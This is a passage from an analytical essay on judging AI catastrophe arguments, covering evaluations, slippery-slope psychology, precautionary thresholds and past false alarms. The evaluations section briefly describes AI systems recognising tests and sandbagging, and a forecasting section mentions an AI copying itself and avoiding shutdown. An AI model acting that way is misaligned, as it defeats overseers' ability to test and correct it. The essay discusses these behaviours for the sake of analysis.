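Confirming one step also has a limited effect on the total. Suppose someone had given a 50% chance that agents would get around their limits, and a 4% chance that all the later steps would follow if they did. Their total was 2%, and becoming certain of the first step raises it to 4%. It should rise further only if the incident also makes the later steps seem more likely to them, as it might if they decide that developers are worse at containing their agents than they had thought.

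### What evaluations can and cannot establish

Most safety frameworks rely on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that these tests can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities, since a model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much. They can't establish an upper bound, because someone else may find a way to get the same model to do more. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

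Barnett and Thiergart conclude that failing to find an ability in an evaluation is not by itself strong evidence that the model lacks it. It can still be some evidence, as the biology trial by Hong and colleagues was. But Hong and colleagues could calculate how likely their trial was to detect an effect of a given size, while evaluators usually cannot reliably tell how much of a model's ability they have missed.

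For misuse by people, evaluators may only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks. This would probably put them ahead of an amateur, though perhaps not ahead of a government. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers can do the same and the advantage mostly disappears.

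Testing a system's own intentions is harder. Evaluators can give it a chance to do harm when it seems that no one is watching. If it does harm, they have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be safe or it may have recognised the test. A system might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Evaluations are also unreliable forecasts of what the next model will be able to do. Developers hope to detect a less dangerous ability before the dangerous one appears, so that they have time to prepare. This fails if the dangerous ability follows before the next scheduled test, or if a single improvement produces both at once. That possibility should worry developers, and it also makes it harder to defend an argument about extinction by pointing to precursor events. If a catastrophe could come without precursors, their absence is weaker evidence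 against the argument, but the argument depends more on theory.

In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers explicitly state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For example, a developer that wants to publish a model's weights because it did badly on biology tests might have to defend these four:

- The tests cover the skills that a novice attacker would lack.
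- The model did as well on them as it could.
- Nobody will get much better results from the published model, even with further training and better supporting software.
- The people in the comparison group had the same tools that an attacker would have without this model.

Outsiders could then dispute each assumption separately. The GPT-4 Turbo results, for instance, are a reason to doubt the third. A stated assumption can still be false, so someone with the necessary expertise also has to be able to reject it. Economic forecasts about AI laws need the same treatment. A study predicting that a law will drive companies abroad should include its assumed compliance costs and the number of companies that actually left the last time someone made that prediction.

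## Why do weak catastrophe arguments persuade?

People sometimes accept a chain argument without having seen evidence for any of its steps. In 2001 the philosopher David Enoch argued that we should therefore avoid slippery slope arguments altogether. We are bad at telling good ones from bad ones, he thought, so anyone who starts using the good ones will end up using the bad ones too. Corner and Hahn (2007) note in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* that this is itself a slippery slope argument. It also depends on the claim that people can't tell the difference, which psychologists can test.

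### Probability, severity and precedent

In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) asked 60 psychology students to each rate how convincing four short arguments were, from 0 to 10. The arguments covered subjects such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. Some versions gave a plausible reason why the first step would lead to the bad outcome, and others gave a weak one. The outcome was either very bad, such as doctors killing patients without their consent, or only moderately bad, such as patients feeling their lives were less worthwhile.

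The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Both responses were reasonable, because the students were judging recommendations, and a more likely or worse outcome is a stronger reason to oppose something. Responding to severity would be a mistake only if the severity made them think the outcome was more likely, and a single rating can't show whether it did.

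Corner and colleagues also studied why one decision seems to lead to another. They invented a dispute about the Finnish countryside, in which places with unusually many large animal species qualify for protection. The status of one place, with 179 species, was undecided. They told some students that a place with 194 species was already protected, and told others that a place with 218 species was. They expected the students given the closer precedent to be more likely to think 179 species was enough to qualify, and to find a slippery slope argument about further protection more convincing.

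*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011) reports three experiments that support this account. The first confirmed the effect of probability. The second, run in two versions, showed that slippery slope arguments are stronger when people put similar items in the same category. In the third, people's confidence in their own classifications predicted how strong they found the argument.

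This is mostly good reasoning. Precedents change which cases people treat as alike, so someone who expects one decision to lead to a similar one is often right. The experiments don't measure how often this happens in government, but they are evidence against Enoch's claim that people can't distinguish good slippery slope arguments from bad ones.

### What a warning reveals about the speaker

Listeners also use a slippery slope argument to work out what the speaker wants. In *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change* (2016), Haigh, Wood and Stewart showed 24 such arguments to 23 people and asked what they could infer about the speaker's attitude. On average, people inferred from 77% of the arguments that the speaker opposed the first step.

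In a second study, 45 students estimated how likely each bad outcome was. Their estimates averaged 18% in general and 25% if someone took the first step. Haigh and colleagues conclude that the arguments had raised the perceived probability. But the students gave both estimates while looking at the argument, so they may already have believed that the first step and the outcome were connected. A group who hadn't seen the arguments would have been a useful comparison.

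If the first step raises the chance of disaster from 18% to 25%, rejecting it makes sense whenever the disaster's harm is more than about 14 times the step's benefit (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14). So people who oppose the first step while thinking the disaster unlikely aren't necessarily confused.

### Quick judgements

The best evidence of bias comes from 15 studies in *And the Next Thing You Know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025). In most of them, people rated short arguments on a nine-point scale from "completely illogical" to "completely logical". Many of the arguments were obviously poor, such as the argument that a baby whose parents give in whenever he cries will end up in prison.

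In one experiment, 501 people rated weak slippery slope arguments. The researchers told half of them to think carefully and made them wait ten seconds before the rating scale appeared. This half gave an average rating of 4.00, compared with 4.49 for the others, so people judged the arguments more generously when they judged them quickly. But the experiment included no good slippery slope arguments, so we don't know whether thinking made people better at telling good arguments from weak ones or just more critical of all of them. Both averages were also below the midpoint of 5, so neither group found the arguments very persuasive overall.

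Conservatives rated the arguments as more logical than liberals did, in samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. The average correlation was 0.24, so political outlook accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings. People with extreme views on either side did not differ reliably from moderates. Anderson and colleagues attribute conservatives' higher ratings to a greater reliance on intuition, which they measured partly with trick questions. One question says that Emily's father has three daughters, the first two named April and May, and asks for the third daughter's name. The intuitive answer is June, but the correct answer is Emily. In one study, intuitive thinking statistically accounted for a little over a quarter of the link between conservatism and the ratings.

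The researchers also collected about 57,000 comments from political communities on Reddit and had ChatGPT score them from 0 to 2 for slippery slope thinking. Comments averaged 0.47 in right-leaning communities and 0.40 in left-leaning ones, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. ChatGPT's scores matched human readers' scores for about two thirds of the comments checked, so such a small difference deserves little weight. Comments that scored higher also received more upvotes, which may help such arguments spread.

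None of this shows that conservatives are more likely to believe catastrophe arguments about AI, because the arguments in the survey were deliberately nonpolitical. An argument that a reporting rule leads to government control of research would probably appeal to different people than an argument that open weights lead to an outbreak.

### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Anderson and colleagues asked another 500 people to rate arguments with or without a middle step. In one short version, if Dan spends an extra $5 today, he will soon be broke. The longer version added that he would spend an extra $20 tomorrow. People rated the longer arguments more logical.

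That is partly reasonable, since a speaker ought to explain how one event leads to another. But the longer story can't be more *probable* than the shorter one. Dan could go broke with or without spending $20 tomorrow, and the longer story covers only the case where he spends it.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people make this mistake about probability too. In the early 1980s they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. This error is called the conjunction effect. The invasion makes the story more convincing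 because it gives the governments a reason to break off relations, but it is also one more event that has to happen.

The unpacking effect is people's tendency to give a higher probability to a list of possibilities than to the general description that covers them. Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people's estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death added up to more than their estimate for "natural causes". Sometimes the list corrects an estimate that was too low because the person forgot a cause, such as cancer. A newly mentioned route to a harm should therefore raise a listener's estimate only if they hadn't already allowed for it.

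Both effects matter for detailed AI scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of the company's models. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems wipe out humanity.

The chance that all of these events happen in that order and on those dates is tiny. The broader claim, that AI could soon become far more capable than people and be hard to control, could still be true. But a reader who finds that claim more likely because the spying was so realistic has made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. One way to avoid it is to cross out each detail and ask whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion doesn't depend on the theft, because OpenBrain could lose control of its systems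 without any spies. It does depend on the assumption that AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the story's timetable relies on that.

AI 2027 argues that writing a full scenario is useful because it reveals questions and connections that would otherwise be missed, and compares the exercise to the American military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. It also makes concrete predictions, and encourages critics to do the same, so that people can later see who was right.

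These are good reasons to write a scenario, and dated predictions are easier to check than vague warnings. But these reasons hold even if readers find the story unlikely. The alternative ending helps a little by reminding readers that events could go differently. But the two versions are identical until late 2027, so they don't show how differently the earlier years could go.

### Headlines and a lecture

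Some critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, who saw none.

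Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The participants had read no argument, so an alarming claim alone seems to have some effect. They remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about catastrophe.

The evidence on distraction was less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction in public opinion. But people can worry about two things at once more easily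 than a legislature can debate two bills, and a survey can't measure how officials and journalists divide their time.

A live talk may have a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event.

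The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from wide ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

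We would expect newcomers to change their opinions more whether they were responding sensibly to new arguments or didn't know the counterarguments. Their confidence also rose the most, which is a little worrying after an hour on a subject where experts disagree so much. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a better design for measuring persuasion, because its survey experiment compares changes of opinion among readers of different articles, including a "doomsday" set. To test how well people reason, researchers would also have to vary the quality of the arguments.

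### When opponents examine each other's arguments

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament with a 22-person adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they hadn't thought about the other side's case.

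The participants also looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Institute expected the answer to one of these top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes could happen and how severe they would be.

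In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and classify each premise. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. The table shows the results for existential risk, with examples of each type of premise.

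| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems would stop bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI will improve gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | Earlier technologies led to countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder is about definitions. On this evidence, the dispute is mostly about what AI will do and what would follow, and relatively little about what people want. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require extremely complex software that never has a bug, with no second chance if it fails.

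Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and most of these pairs never spoke to each other, so a conversation might have resolved some differences. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented, but this check didn't cover the models' judgement of which disagreements were fundamental.

Koçak and colleagues also found that 76% of conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. These unstated premises may help weak arguments persuade. A listener who hears that superintelligent AI would escape our control has to imagine how, and will probably choose the explanation they find most plausible. Two listeners can then agree with the speaker while believing different arguments, neither of which the speaker has defended.

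### Who gains from the conclusion?

When people can't judge an argument, they often ask who benefits from it. An essay in the online science magazine Undark asks why the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about extinction. It suggests that they sacrifice less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm AI already does. Critics have also dismissed warnings about particular withheld models as publicity.

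These motives are real, but they push people toward different conclusions. An AI laboratory may gain customers if people think its models are dangerously powerful, and may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But it would lose a great deal if a government stopped it from training new models. Its investors share those interests. Chip makers sell more when developers train larger models, so they benefit if people conclude that large training runs need no restriction. People who warn about AI have interests too, since safety organisations depend on donors who take the risk seriously, and Soares is selling a book.

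A motive to make a claim weakens the claim as evidence, but doesn't turn it into evidence of the opposite. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a law would drive companies abroad. A company that would have to pay to comply would warn of this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so its warning should raise your estimate to 27%. If the warning came instead from a supporter of the law, who would give it 50% of the time if it were true and only 5% of the time if it were false, your estimate should rise from 20% to 71%. If a company would give the warning whatever the facts were, your estimate should stay at 20% rather than fall.

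In the last of their studies, Haigh and colleagues described some speakers as supporters of the proposal they were warning about. Participants found those speakers less persuasive, even though a supporter who admits a danger has less reason to exaggerate it. The participants may have thought that these speakers were contradicting themselves.

Motive matters most when we have to take someone's word for a premise. If a developer says its unreleased model can find serious security flaws, outsiders can't check this without access to the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests, and the developer's motive hardly matters. So a suspicious motive is a reason to ask for an independent check, preferably by someone whose income doesn't depend on the result and who is free to publish it. A refusal to allow that check is a better reason for doubt than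 the developer's financial motive.

### Why sound warnings also fail

*Big Bang, Low Bar* describes how an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present risks. A week later, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought that claims about existential risk sounded more like religion than research. But critics could give the same replies to a well-supported warning, because present risks can exist alongside future ones and a true claim can sound religious.

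The conjunction effect can also make a good warning less persuasive. An honest expert might say that attackers could misuse a model in several ways and that nobody knows which they would choose. This is more likely to be true than a detailed story about one attacker, but it gives listeners less to imagine. A reassuring story can also be more vivid than this warning, for example if it describes exactly how a safety team would notice a problem and switch the system off.

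People assume that someone who gives a warning opposes the plan, so they may also treat the warning as an argument for one side. An engineer who reports a fault in a model may only want another week to fix it, but colleagues who want to release the model may think the engineer is against releasing it at all. If so, they argue about the release instead of examining the fault.

Earlier false alarms make this worse. If an office fire alarm goes off every week, staff reasonably stop responding to it, and they may stay at their desks during a real fire. They have reason to trust the alarm less, but not to ignore smoke. Similarly, a forecaster's failed predictions are a reason to give less weight to their next estimate, but not to a new test result that other people have repeated.

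A sound warning can include a story without depending on it. The person giving the warning can first give the probability of the general outcome, then describe one way it could happen and say that it is only an example.

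## How likely must a harm be to justify a restriction?

Even a well-supported probability of harm can't settle whether a restriction is justified. That also depends on how bad the harm would be, how much of the risk the restriction would remove, and what people would give up because of it. People insure their houses against fire although most houses never burn down, but nobody evacuates a city over a one in a million chance of a gas explosion.

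### The simplest threshold

Suppose a disaster would cost L and has probability p if nobody acts. The expected loss is then pL. A restriction costs C, whether or not the disaster was coming, and removes a fraction r of the risk. With the restriction in place, the total expected cost is

C + (1 − r)pL

The restriction pays if this is less than pL. Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides gives C < rpL, so the restriction pays when

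p > C / (rL)

Suppose a developer could wait three months before publishing a model's weights, while companies that sell synthetic DNA improve their checks on orders. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the wait costs $50 million and removes 10% of the risk of an outbreak that would kill 100,000 people. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss, L, is $1 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of the outbreak is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

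Suppose a government is considering a permanent ban on publishing the weights of any frontier model. The ban would cost $100 billion in lost research, competition and security work. It would remove only half of the risk, because foreign developers would continue to publish weights. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance of the outbreak is above 20%.

The illustrative figures for the five-step argument against publishing weights gave a probability of 0.57%. That is more than ten times the threshold for the delay but about a thirty-fifth of the threshold for the ban, so the same warning can justify the delay without justifying the ban. The ban would cover many models, though. If there were twenty, each with an independent 0.57% chance of leading to the outbreak, the total probability would be about 11%, which is still too low. But if the outbreak would kill a million people, the ban's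 threshold falls to 2%, well below that total. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to defend the estimated death toll as carefully as the probability.

The ban also has to be better than cheaper restrictions. A rule that delayed all twenty models by three months would cost $1 billion and remove 10% of the risk. Replacing that rule with the ban would cost another $99 billion and remove another 40%, so the ban is the better choice only if the probability is above 25%.

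A delay is worth more if somebody uses the time to learn something. Suppose three months of testing would catch 80% of the models that would lead to an outbreak, and the developer would then withhold them. The delay would remove 80% of the risk, and its threshold would fall to one in 16,000. If the tests also led the developer to withhold 5% of harmless models, each worth $1 billion, the expected cost would rise by about $50 million and the threshold would rise to one in 8,000.

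The delay also ends by itself, whereas a ban keeps costing money until a legislature repeals it, even if the danger turns out to be small. An expiry date would make the ban more like the delay, but only if legislators re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

People who want to stop a law can use the same formula. For them, dropping the law is the precaution, and C is the value of the protection the public gives up. In the earlier example, a country with the law had a 4.2% chance of permanently losing control of AI technology to a rival. Suppose the chance would be 3.5% even without the law. Dropping the law removes only a sixth of the risk. If the loss would cost $2 trillion and the law's protection is worth $20 billion, the threshold is 6%. The 4.2% risk is below that, so the warning doesn't justify dropping the law.

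The formula treats one loss of $1 trillion as exactly as bad as a thousand losses of $1 billion, although a country may recover from the thousand smaller losses and not from the single large one. That is a reason to accept a somewhat lower probability threshold for very large harms. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the costs of a restriction and who benefits. A ban might cost small companies a great deal and protect people in other countries, and some of those companies could reasonably object even if the total benefits exceeded the total costs.

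### Manson and the many gods

The threshold C/(rL) shrinks as L grows. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero, and any possibility of extinction justifies any restriction. Some versions of the precautionary principle (roughly, "better safe than sorry") lead to the same result.

Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. As Turner and Hartzell explain, the damage condition is the kind of harm that triggers the principle, the knowledge condition is how much we must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is what we should then do. The versions differ widely in strength. Under the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A company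 could comply while taking no measures, as long as it gave a reason other than scientific uncertainty. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 went further, calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and for the people behind the activity to bear the burden of proof.

We get the catastrophe principle by writing "catastrophe" in the first blank and "it is possible" in the second. Manson compares it to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, and no earthly pleasure is worth that risk. The usual objection is that a different god might exist who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Belief could then lead to eternal suffering too, so the wager gives no reason to choose belief over unbelief.

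We can add Manson's objection to the formula. Let q be the probability that the restriction itself causes an equally bad catastrophe. The restriction now pays when

C + (1 − r)pL + qL < pL

which rearranges to

p > (C/L + q) / r

If L is enormous, C/L is almost zero and the condition becomes p > q/r, which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe. For example, if the restriction would remove half of the risk (r = 0.5) but has a 0.1% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself (q = 0.001), the original risk p must be above 0.2%. Pointing out how terrible extinction would be can't settle the argument in this case, because the restriction could cause it too.

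So Manson's objection defeats anyone who knows only that both catastrophes are possible, but not someone with evidence that one is more likely. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, denies in its title that concern about AI has this flaw, and many people's concern doesn't. Someone who has reasons for putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% is making a claim about risk that others can dispute like any other. The comparison with Pascal fits people who say that the probability doesn't matter because the stakes are so high.

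### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

Defenders of precaution have tried to say which possible catastrophes deserve a response. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule can be applied without probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5, depending on what happens. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

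Gardiner therefore accepts maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

- We have no reliable probabilities.
- We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes we can't accept.
- The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

Buying insurance often meets these conditions. A three-month delay before publishing weights might meet the second, since most users would hardly notice it. A permanent ban is much less likely to meet it, because many people care a lot about the medicines and security tools that open-weight models might help create.

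The word "guarantees" causes a further problem. If foreign developers would still publish their weights, an outbreak is possible with or without the ban, so the worst outcome includes an outbreak either way. The ban makes an outbreak less likely, but probability plays no part in maximin. Under maximin, the ban would be the wrong choice, because an outbreak plus the ban's drawbacks is worse than an outbreak alone.

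The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives an example with the same structure, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as −5, and the death of the lake counts as −12. The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they don't, so under maximin they should do nothing. Under another rule, minimax regret, they should choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smaller. Adding the chemical would at worst waste 5. Doing nothing would at worst lose 7, because the lake would die (−12) when the chemical (−5) could have saved it. Under minimax regret, they should therefore add it. Supporters of each rule regard it as the precautionary one, so a politician who says that a decision "follows the precautionary principle" hasn't explained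 which rule was used.

The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that precautions should be proportional to the threat. This requires consistency, which means that a version of the precautionary principle must not forbid the precaution it recommends. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to stop a release, then a 1% chance that stopping the release leads to catastrophe must be enough to rule out stopping it. Proportionality also requires efficiency, which means choosing the precaution with the fewest bad side effects from those that pass this test. There are usually several options, and Turner and Hartzell distinguish giving up an activity from making the harm less likely, limiting its size, and repairing the damage. In the outbreak example, a government could forbid publication, require DNA companies to check their orders, stockpile protective equipment, or set up a fund for victims in advance.

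Under David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, we should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent, a close analogy or a good fit with what we already know. It can be plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen. In practice, it isn't enough to say that "an AI model might somehow end civilisation". Somebody has to describe a credible chain of events, with a cause and some evidence for each step.

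Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can say how much evidence is enough. If a slight indication is enough, every activity counts as a threat, but if the standard is high, the precautionary principle does not apply when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it. This is a good objection to a single standard for all precautions. The threshold formula suggests that the standard should rise with how burdensome the precaution is, so a weak but credible argument could support three months of testing, while only a strong one could support a ban.

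### How often were past alarms false?

People who oppose a restriction often say that earlier warnings came to nothing. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked this claim for health and environmental warnings. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases that someone had called needless regulation. Four of these met both of their conditions for a false alarm, which were that a government had regulated the suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't there.

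| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists haven't settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The regulation reduced one risk and raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
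| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a crop disease that American officials expected to return in 1971, swine flu in 1976, and the danger of eating irradiated food.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 accusations of false alarm and found that only 4 held up. This doesn't mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. To find out how often warnings are right, they would have needed a list of all warnings, including those that were soon forgotten. Most of their cases also came from a few books by critics of regulation, who had included some very weak examples. The ozone hole was real, which is evidence that those critics chose their examples badly, but much weaker evidence about whether the next warning is right.

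Their definition also lowers the count of false alarms. It excludes the mistaken fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. The four false alarms make up an eighth of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classify as real risks or false alarms. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or about a third. Another 32 cases are unsettled and could raise or lower the share considerably. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

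They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that people who cite a long list of past false alarms should check the list. Someone who dismisses a warning about AI because "they said that about everything" is relying on such a list, and most of the alarms on the list studied here were either not false or still unsettled. But those alarms concerned chemicals, food and disease, where the argument is often a single causal claim that laboratories can test. Warnings that depend on five uncertain steps could easily prove false more often.

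### The swine flu decision

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two popular theories about flu cycles also suggested that an epidemic was due. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

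Hansen and Tickner give enough figures to try out the formula. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its planned cost if the chance of a pandemic was above about 4%, using the 1957 figure, or 7%, using the 1968 one. The programme was a reasonable bet given what experts believed at the time.

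The pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often among them. By mid-December, 107 cases had been reported, six of them fatal. Settlements and legal costs brought the total cost to roughly $224 million, which raises the thresholds to about 6% and 11%, without counting the deaths.

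One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957, only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. If storing the vaccine would have prevented a quarter of the loss instead of half, and vaccinating at once cost $90 million more, mainly because of the lawsuits, then vaccinating at once was the better choice only if the chance of a 1957-sized pandemic was above about 5%. Storage wasn't obviously right, but it was close enough to deserve a proper discussion, and according to the minutes the committee never really had one.

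New evidence also arrived after the decision. Researchers in England gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys suggested that the disease was mild. Officials said they reconsidered the programme several times, but they continued it until the side effects appeared, so whether a decision is reversible also depends on whether the people in charge are willing to reverse it.

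### Can we recognise a correct warning by its author?

When the evidence is hard to judge, people look at who is giving the warning. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, former American security officials, tried to make this systematic in their 2017 book *Warnings*. They call someone who correctly predicts a disaster and is ignored a "Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth. Their criteria cover the warning, the people who must act on it, the person giving it and the critics.

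The typical Cassandra is a recognised expert who works from data, questions what colleagues take for granted and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. The predicted disaster has usually never happened before, so it sounds outlandish, and nobody in government is clearly in charge of it. Critics reply that the issue needs more study or that this is the wrong time. Some of them have built careers on the older view.

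Clarke and Eddy derived these criteria from disasters that people had correctly predicted, such as the flooding of New Orleans in 2005 and Bernard Madoff's fraud. Those cases show how many correct warners meet the criteria, but we also need to know how many mistaken ones do. Suppose that 10% of serious warnings are correct and that 80% of the people who give them meet the criteria. If 60% of mistaken warners also meet them, learning that someone does raises the probability that they are right from 10% to only 13%. If 10% of mistaken warners meet them, the probability rises to 47%. Judging by how widely people use the criteria in conversation, nobody seems to have measured how many mistaken warners meet them.

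The officials who warned about swine flu were wrong, even though they were experts, used data and felt responsible for the public's safety. The criteria about critics and decision-makers are even weaker evidence, because people ignore cranks for the same reasons they ignore Cassandras. These criteria are more useful for explaining why a good warning was ignored than for identifying one. Clarke and Eddy also profile several people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI. He fits parts of their description well, which is a reason to read his arguments but only weak evidence that they are correct.

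### The year 2000 problem

In the 1990s many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail. Governments and companies spent, by most estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little happened, and many people decided that the warnings were a false alarm.

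We would expect a quiet New Year in 2000 if the Y2K danger was imaginary, but also if it was real and the repairs worked. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that if it was real, the repairs had a 90% chance of preventing serious trouble. After a quiet New Year, their probability that the danger had been real should have fallen only from 50% to 47%, so most people who changed their minds that morning did so on very little evidence.

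Places that made few repairs are much better evidence. If an unprepared country had only a 20% chance of escaping a real danger unharmed, a quiet New Year there should reduce the 50% to 17%. Some countries did spend little and have few problems, as sceptics point out, but those countries often depended less on old software, and they also benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere. Some systems that nobody had properly repaired did go wrong. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and more than 150 women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

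So the fault was real, and some of the spending was probably unnecessary. The programmers had a great advantage over people who warn about AI because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened.

This prevention problem makes successful precautions look foolish, and officials who expect blame for a wasted programme but no credit for a prevented disaster may do too little. It also gives people who give bad warnings an excuse, because when the disaster they predicted doesn't happen, they can claim to have prevented it. Whether people call OpenAI's caution over its language model GPT-2 in 2019 a false alarm or a success, they need evidence of what would have happened without it. It is best to prepare for this dispute before the predicted date, when the person giving the warning can write down what should happen in places that take no precautions and what smaller failures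 the precautions should reveal. Programmers preparing for the year 2000, for example, found many date faults in their software.

### Bengio's case for precaution

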